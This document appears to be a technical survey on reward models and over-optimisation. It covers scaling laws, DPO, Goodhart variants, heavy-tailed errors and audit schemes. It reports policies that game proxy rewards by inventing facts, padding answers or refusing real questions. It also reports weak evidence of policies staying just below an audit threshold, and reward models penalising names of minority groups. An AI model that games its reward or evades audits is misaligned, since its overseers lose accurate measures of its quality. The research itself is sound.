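### Scoring every one-word answer

The studies so far tested features that researchers already suspected. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant about 256,000 answers for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

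The results differed even between reward models from the same developer. One built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. One built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

The researchers compared the scores with people's views using EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a reward model put two randomly chosen items in the same order as the users' ranking about 65% of the time. Two reward models put them in the same order as each other about 78% of the time. The reward models tended to rank technology and nature lower than the users did. Users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320.

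The reward models also gave low scores to terms for some groups of people. "Black people" ranked about 203rd with users but 6,591st on average with the reward models, out of more than 7,000 items. In a search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the greatest and the worst thing ever. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in rejected answers in the data used to teach harmlessness, and that the models therefore learn to penalise the names themselves. They did not test this explanation, and poor documentation of the training data makes such explanations hard to check.

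When the researchers asked for the best thing, the models' scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models. The researchers suggest that asking raters only which answer is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to distinguish between bad answers.

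The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word was, this held for five of the ten models when the question was about the greatest thing and for eight when it was about the worst. The tendency may come from the base model, which learns word frequencies before any training on preference data.

Some of these results may reflect the test more than ordinary use. Reward models mostly learn from full answers, and a single word gives them little to judge. EloEverything's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and the website asked which item they ranked higher rather than which was the greatest. But the differences between reward models can't come from the website, since all of them scored the same list.

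### What the base model brings

A reward model starts training with most of what its base model learned from ordinary text. In the 2025 study, the choice of base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked words. But the models' positions on RewardBench could also account for most of that quarter, so the comparison could not isolate the base model's effect.

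*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect directly. It used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships, such as love and friendship). Ten open reward models scored the words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

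When ranking answers for the best thing, reward models built on Llama placed agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured communion words. On average, the Gemma models' top ten answers included 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten also had more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), but by a smaller margin. For the worst thing, the pattern between the two groups reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values.

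A second dictionary, covering moral concerns, gave less clear results. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. This looks more like a general preference for those words than a moral value.

The same split between agency and communion appeared in the language models themselves, both after they had learned to follow instructions and before. To find the largest differences, the researchers used the idea behind DPO, in which the ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. For a word to which Gemma gives probability $p$ and Llama gives $q$, their score is

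$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

The first factor gives less weight to words that neither model would use. Among the 85,517 shared tokens in the main comparison, "Freedom" had the highest score, meaning Llama favoured it most, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

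Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap in values narrowed during about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The raters were also the same, so the base model is the best explanation for the remaining gap.

Training probably does little to change the network's existing preference between freedom and love because few comparisons in the preference data depend on which matters more. Many scoring functions therefore fit the data about equally well, whichever value they favor.

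In experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially. That was still not enough to close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did.

Another pair of reward models, built on Llama and Gemma by a different team, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. The 100,000 figure comes from two small base models and one kind of value, so it should not be treated as a general threshold. The researchers did not train any policies with these reward models, so they did not measure how much of the difference would appear in a chatbot's answers.

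## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against its reward model?

Training a policy to maximise a reward model's scores usually improves its answers at first. If the optimisation continues, the scores keep rising but the answers stop improving, and in many experiments they get worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

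### A large reward model in place of people

Researchers have to measure true quality at many levels of optimisation to trace its rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered human labels too expensive for this, because the differences are small and each measurement needs many labels. They instead treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality.

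This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In such experiments, the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the difference in size reflects the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

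One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, which scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model, below the starting policy's average of 0. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and only the average over many prompts gives a smooth curve.

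### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, it follows from n alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that score lower than the chosen one. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, the density of $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log u$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

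With n = 256, this gives 5.55 − 1.00, or about 4.5 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Doubling a large n adds only about 0.7 nats.

The formula assumes that the policy almost never repeats an answer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that it otherwise gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a policy always answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?", choosing among 256 samples changes nothing, so the true KL divergence is zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate for such cases.

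### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold reward $R$ in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. Broadly, $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain diminishes. This $\beta$ is different from the one that sets the strength of the KL penalty.

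The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A chart caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

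Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n sampling. These are invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak is then at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

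The first 16 samples bring 90% of the possible gain. Over-optimisation then sets in slowly, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The gold reward returns to zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million samples.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

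The best-of-n law has unusually good support. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It implies that the gold reward rises infinitely steeply at the very start, which can't be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

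### What delays the decline

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could be held constant across sizes, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew.

A smaller $\beta$ gives its full benefit only if the policy can move far enough from its starting point. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ would double the peak gold reward to 2.0, but best-of-n sampling would need 24 million samples to reach that peak. At n = 256, the gold reward would be 1.56, up from 1.00 with the original $\beta$.

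More data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same data didn't help. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to do clearly better than guessing, although the researchers say other internal results contradicted this.

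Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing law relating gold reward to the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 samples. The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 brings about 90% of the gain of increasing them from 3,000 to 30,000, but requires ten times as many additional comparisons.

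For the smallest proxy, the square-root fit explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. The square root was a significantly better fit for the larger proxies. The shape also held with noisy labels, when about a third of the choices went against the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues support the curve with a theorem. If the policy may move at most $K$ nats, then

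$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Once $\log(1+2pM)$ is smaller than $K$, letting the policy move further does not raise this limit. They therefore suggest increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The theorem assumes that each answer's gold reward is independent of every other's, so comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers, so the theorem is more useful as an explanation of the curve's shape than as a limit on what a real system can achieve. The experiment collected 300 comparisons for each prompt, so its smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and its largest 1,000. The improvement may come as much from the variety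 of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

### The policy's size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

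Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise. Some changes to a policy, such as preferring one synonym to another, add to KL divergence without affecting the reward. A safe KL limit for one method therefore can't be applied to the other. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

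Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy reward at a given KL divergence rose but the gold reward did not. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

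DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no new answers during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how strongly to hold the policy near its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

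The trained models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With loose settings, performance often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

The three methods differ in their loss. Let $x$ be the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the score that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities:

| Method | Loss | Effect once the gap is larger than 1 |
|---|---|---|
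| DPO | $-\log \sigma(x)$ | Keeps widening the gap |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\ 1-x)$ | Leaves the gap alone |
| IPO | $(x-1)^2$ | Narrows the gap again |

IPO moved the policy least and was the least prone to over-optimisation, showing little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately under all three methods.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these results well, but a curve shaped like the best-of-n law fitted them about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms the rise and fall but does not show which formula describes it.

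Over-optimisation can happen here because the loss only constrains answers that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for each of these two over the other. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy also makes them equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% achieve this, and so do 1%, 1% and 98%, even though no rater saw the third answer. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

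### A case where quality levelled off

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied over-optimisation with terms from economics. Rent-seeking means gaining income by working the rules instead of producing something of value. In their comparison, the policy is a firm, the reward model is a regulator that pays it, and the gold reward is the public's welfare. An answer's "rent" is its proxy score minus its gold score, after both have been put on the same scale. Their "capture index" is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not back up:

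$$\text{unbacked share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

If the proxy reward rises by 2.0 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share of the proxy gain is 40%. "Deadweight loss" is the drop in gold reward from its peak to the end of training.

The researchers used small models from three families: Qwen, Llama and OLMo. The gold reward was the average of two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. All the proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so the researchers trained it on only 3,000 comparisons, which brought its accuracy down to that of the others. They tested all three families with best-of-n sampling, but only Qwen and Llama with reinforcement learning. Both proxies in the reinforcement learning experiments had a pairwise accuracy of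 79.8%.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. But the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unmatched share of the proxy gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

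Any imperfect proxy will leave some of the gain unbacked. The two proxies' scores correlated at about 0.71 with the gold reward. If the relationship is linear, answers that score 1 standard deviation higher on the proxy will average about 0.71 standard deviations higher on the gold reward, which leaves 29% unbacked even if the policy has found no particular weakness. The observed 41% to 66% is clearly higher than that, but less striking than it first seems.

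More training data reduced the problem. With best-of-64 sampling, the average unbacked share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. It mattered little whether the proxy and the policy came from the same family. Proxies scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high from the start, but this advantage did not grow under optimisation.

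### One proxy taught invention, the other evasion

Wang and colleagues then asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up laws and novels:

| Policy | Reward model | Facts answered correctly | Facts left unanswered | Invents details about made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
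| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained with the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time, but the starting policies already did so in most cases. The Llama proxy had a larger effect. Policies trained with it invented far less, but they also stopped answering real questions and typically explained how to look up the answer.

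The scores explain much of this. The Qwen proxy scored the starting policies' answers 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher when they invented details than when they were honestly uncertain. For the Qwen policy, the Llama proxy scored the two about equally at first, and later scored evasive answers higher. So two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy pushed policies towards opposite faults. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly reports that reward models of similar accuracy can produce different policies.

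The policies were already sycophantic before training and stayed about as sycophantic afterwards. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not an answer adopted a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when it did. Optimisation therefore strengthened faults that raised the proxy score, but not sycophancy, which had little effect on it.

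Formatting and length account for part of the rest. Stripping headings, lists and similar formatting from the answers removed 35% of the unbacked reward for the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% for policies trained with the Llama proxy. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the unbacked reward, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy, though this estimate overlaps with the one for formatting. In the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

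### Checking a few answers during training

Developers could limit over-optimisation by checking some answers more carefully during training. Wang and colleagues simulated such audits for the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. An audited answer received its gold score instead of its proxy score, and paid a fine if the proxy had overrated it by too much:

$$\text{reward} = \text{gold score} - F \times \max(0,\ \text{proxy score} - \text{gold score} - \tau)$$

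The tolerance $\tau$ for overrating was high enough to exempt 90% of the starting policy's answers from fines. The researchers kept the average fine constant, so they used $F = 50$ with an audit rate of 2% and $F = 5$ with a rate of 20%. If audited, an answer overrated by 0.1 more than the tolerance would lose 5 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Because audits put the gold reward into training, it could no longer serve as an independent test. The researchers therefore had two language models from a fourth family, Gemma, compare the final policy's answers with the starting policy's:

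| Condition | Share of answers audited | Fine $F$ | Comparisons won | Unbacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Gold score, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Moderate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% | −26% |

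Wang and colleagues conclude that frequent mild audits work better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, but most of that gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% added only half a point, so the results are mainly evidence against very rare audits. One likely reason rare audits do worse is that huge, occasional fines make training erratic, because a few answers dominate each update.

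The rare, severe audits halved the unbacked share but hardly improved the answers. Reducing the gap between proxy and gold reward therefore does not necessarily improve quality.

Targeted audits checked an answer when its proxy score was much higher than the score from the Llama-based proxy. They gave the best result of any partial audit, slightly ahead of random audits of 20% of answers. However, the share of answers audited rose from the intended 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Per audit, targeted audits raised the win rate about as much as random audits of 5% of answers.

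A policy could also learn to stay just below a known audit threshold. Tax researchers look for evasion by counting taxpayers who report incomes just below a cut-off, and Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the gap between the two proxies' scores. They found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these results runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

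In this experiment, each audit required one evaluation by the gold reward model. If people did the auditing, each audit would require a careful human judgement. Training produced 307,200 answers, so auditing 5% of them would take about 15,000 judgements for a single training run of a small model.

### Why the results differ

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall after its peak, while Wang and colleagues saw it level off. For best-of-n sampling, these results don't really conflict, because Wang and colleagues stopped at n = 256, or 4.5 nats, and Gao and colleagues continued to 10 nats. In the worked example above, the gold reward at n = 256 is still within 1% of its peak.

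For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty. This is plausible because Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their main runs and found that adding one acted like early stopping. The direct evidence is weak, though. Runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007 standard deviations of gold reward after the peak, and one with a weaker penalty lost 0.067. But the main runs all used the same penalty and lost between 0.00 and 0.10, so the weaker penalty made no clear difference. The penalty also hadn't kept the main policies close to their starting points, as they had moved 112 to 261 nats away.

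The size of the proxies may also matter. Gao and colleagues ran several of their experiments on proxies with 12 million parameters, about 500 times smaller than their gold model. Wang and colleagues' proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters, about 4 to 8 times smaller than their gold model. Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so this difference would favour a plateau in Wang and colleagues' results. But Wang and colleagues trained the proxies they used for reinforcement learning on far fewer comparisons, which should have had the opposite effect.

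Average reward can also level off while a policy gets much worse on some prompts. When the Llama policy was trained with the Llama proxy, the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%, yet its average gold reward stayed close to its peak. The prompts used to measure that average rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions.

### What a gold model cannot show about people

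A gold reward model gives each answer one consistent score, while people disagree, hesitate and change their minds. It can also be wrong. For the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 samples described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored it 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the experiment counted the pothole as the better answer.

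The gold model's errors are harder to rule out on optimised answers, because it has seen few like them in training. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, the policy can exploit both, and the measured gold reward will be too high. Gao and colleagues say that correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not carry over to people. They also warn that their scaling laws may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

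In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human raters. They trained summarisation policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and raters compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation the raters liked them less and less while the reward model predicted further improvement. The most heavily optimised policies had moved about 250 nats from the starting policy. The study confirms that over-optimisation also occurs when people judge the outputs instead of an artificial gold model, but it doesn't test whether their judgements follow either law.

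Reward models can remain useful under more moderate optimisation. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their trained policies, their later reward models still matched raters' choices 62% of the time. Agreement for ROUGE, an older word-counting measure, had fallen to about 50%, no better than guessing.

Human raters are not a perfect gold standard either. The hurried raters studied by Wen and colleagues increasingly approved of answers that were barely more accurate. A gold model that perfectly imitated those raters would have scored the answers as improving.

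## Why do small errors in the score grow under optimisation?

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selecting for high scores therefore favours overrated answers, so the average error among the selected answers grows even though the reward model has not changed. How much harm this does depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong and how large its errors can be.

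### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. They illustrate them with wind speeds, school tests and a bounty on cobras, but all four can also occur when a reward model scores answers:

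| Kind | What goes wrong | Example from answer scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | Among 100 equally good answers, the winner is the one the reward model overrates most |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds | Longer answers were better in the training data, which stopped at 500 words, so the policy writes 3,000 |
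| Causal | Changing a feature that merely accompanies quality does not change quality | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds padding |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | A policy works out how the reward model grades and writes text to manipulate it |

The two length examples are based on ones from Gao and colleagues, whose over-optimisation experiments appear above. A single policy can show several kinds at once. For instance, even one sentence of padding is useless, and extreme length can make an answer worse.

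### Independent noise disappoints but never causes a decline

The regressional kind is the simplest to work out. Let $V$ be an answer's true value, $X$ the reward model's error and $U = V + X$ the proxy reward. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 0.5.

An answer that scores $u$ and has a true value of $v$ must have an error of $u - v$. Multiplying the probability densities of that value and that error gives

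$$p(v \mid u) \;\propto\; e^{-v^2/2}\; e^{-(u-v)^2/(2 \times 0.5)} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{3}{2}\left(v - \frac{2}{3}u\right)^2}$$

This is a normal curve centred on two thirds of the score. An answer that scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 2, and the remaining point is error. For any two variances, the rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\; u$$

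A developer who takes the scores literally will overestimate how good the answers are, and by more at higher scores. An answer that scores 6 is worth 4 on average. But the average true value is always a positive fraction of the score, so a higher score always means a better answer on average. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true value, each extra point of score would still bring an average real improvement of a tenth of a point.

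The same holds for a policy trained with a KL penalty. The exact solution from the first section weights each answer by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the true value, the second factor doesn't change how true values are distributed. The policy's answers are therefore as good on average as if it had been trained on the true value with the same $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average proxy reward is 3 and the average true value is 2. The KL divergence is 3 nats, of which 2 come from favouring answers with higher true value and 1 comes from favouring answers with higher error, which doesn't improve them.

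Gao and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed true values, the rule holds if the noise is also normal and holds approximately if the noise stays within narrow bounds. In their experiments, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so they conclude that either the noise was of another kind or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. The reward models described above overrated jargon and vague claims, so their errors depended on the answer.

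*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example of how much this matters. True values again have a variance of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but on mediocre answers, with true values between −1 and 1, it makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so they don't bias the score towards good or bad answers.

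Answers that score 2 are worth about 0.9 on average, but answers that score 4 are worth only about 0.3. An average answer can reach a score of 4 with an error of two standard deviations, while a perfectly scored answer must be four standard deviations better than average. Nearly all the answers that score 4 are therefore mediocre ones that got lucky. At still higher scores, the average true value slowly recovers but never exceeds 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest error.)

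This is a real decline, and it only requires the reward model to be less reliable on mediocre answers than on excellent ones. It can happen without unusual answers or enormous errors.

### Distribution shift

Optimisation moves a policy away from the kinds of answers its reward model learned from. Because of this distribution shift, good average accuracy on the old answers may be weak evidence of accuracy on the new ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them.

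Imagine that one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers contains an odd phrase that the reward model overrates by 10 points. All other answers score 0, and correctly so. The average error is then only 0.001 points. The ideal policy from the first section would use the phrase this often:

| $\beta$ | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
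| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 99.998% |

The phrase goes from rare to typical when $\beta$ falls from 2 to 1. A sudden change like this is one way a policy could seem fine for most of a training run and then deteriorate quickly.

If the phrase were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, and the share at $\beta = 1$ would drop from 69% to 18%. A lower average error helps, but a small enough $\beta$ will make the phrase common however rare it was to begin with.

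A policy optimised against a reward model with low average test error can still have high regret, meaning that its true reward falls far short of the best achievable. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low average test error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. However, no fixed level of average error is low enough for every data distribution, so a developer can't pick a target error and assume that any reward model that meets it is safe to optimise.

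Their result covers the worst case, and neural networks usually do better. In a LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers say it is not yet known how far these worst-case failures explain the errors people see in RLHF.

The problem also occurs outside language. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a learned simulator could be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial step that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied reward models in small artificial environments and simulated control tasks. They found failures when they reused a learned reward model to train a new policy from scratch, so a reward model can work for the policy trained alongside it without having captured the task.

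But distance from the starting policy is only a rough guide to the risk of harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a policy can move a long way in a direction where the scores stay accurate, or do harm with a small move towards a nearby mistake. Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented facts looks like the second case. Their Qwen proxy already scored invented facts above honest uncertainty in the starting policies' own answers, so training only had to increase the frequency of a fault that was already common.

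### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can fail completely if errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

Take an error distribution in which errors above $t$ occur with probability $1/t^3$. A policy could produce such answers with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average proxy reward by roughly 10 points or more. The table shows the KL divergence it needs, compared with normally distributed errors with a variance of 1:

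| Size of error, $t$ | Share of answers with such an error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can raise its average score by occasionally giving answers whose scores are far too high. The larger these errors are, the less often the policy needs them for the same gain, so it can stay close to the starting policy and incur very little KL penalty. If the extreme errors are unrelated to quality, its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in true value.

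The true value can also decline. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of a goal and an error, without a KL penalty. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the top-scoring answers with higher scores tend to have lower true values.

The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering $\beta$ then raises the average true value without limit, because independent errors use up some of the KL divergence but don't make the answers worse. The proof needs errors to be both light-tailed and independent, so it doesn't cover the earlier example, where the errors on mediocre answers were light-tailed but depended on quality.

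Even with heavy tails, training may not find a catastrophic policy. Many other kinds of policy also score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the reward, but this has a drawback if true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a share-trading AI system would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

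### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

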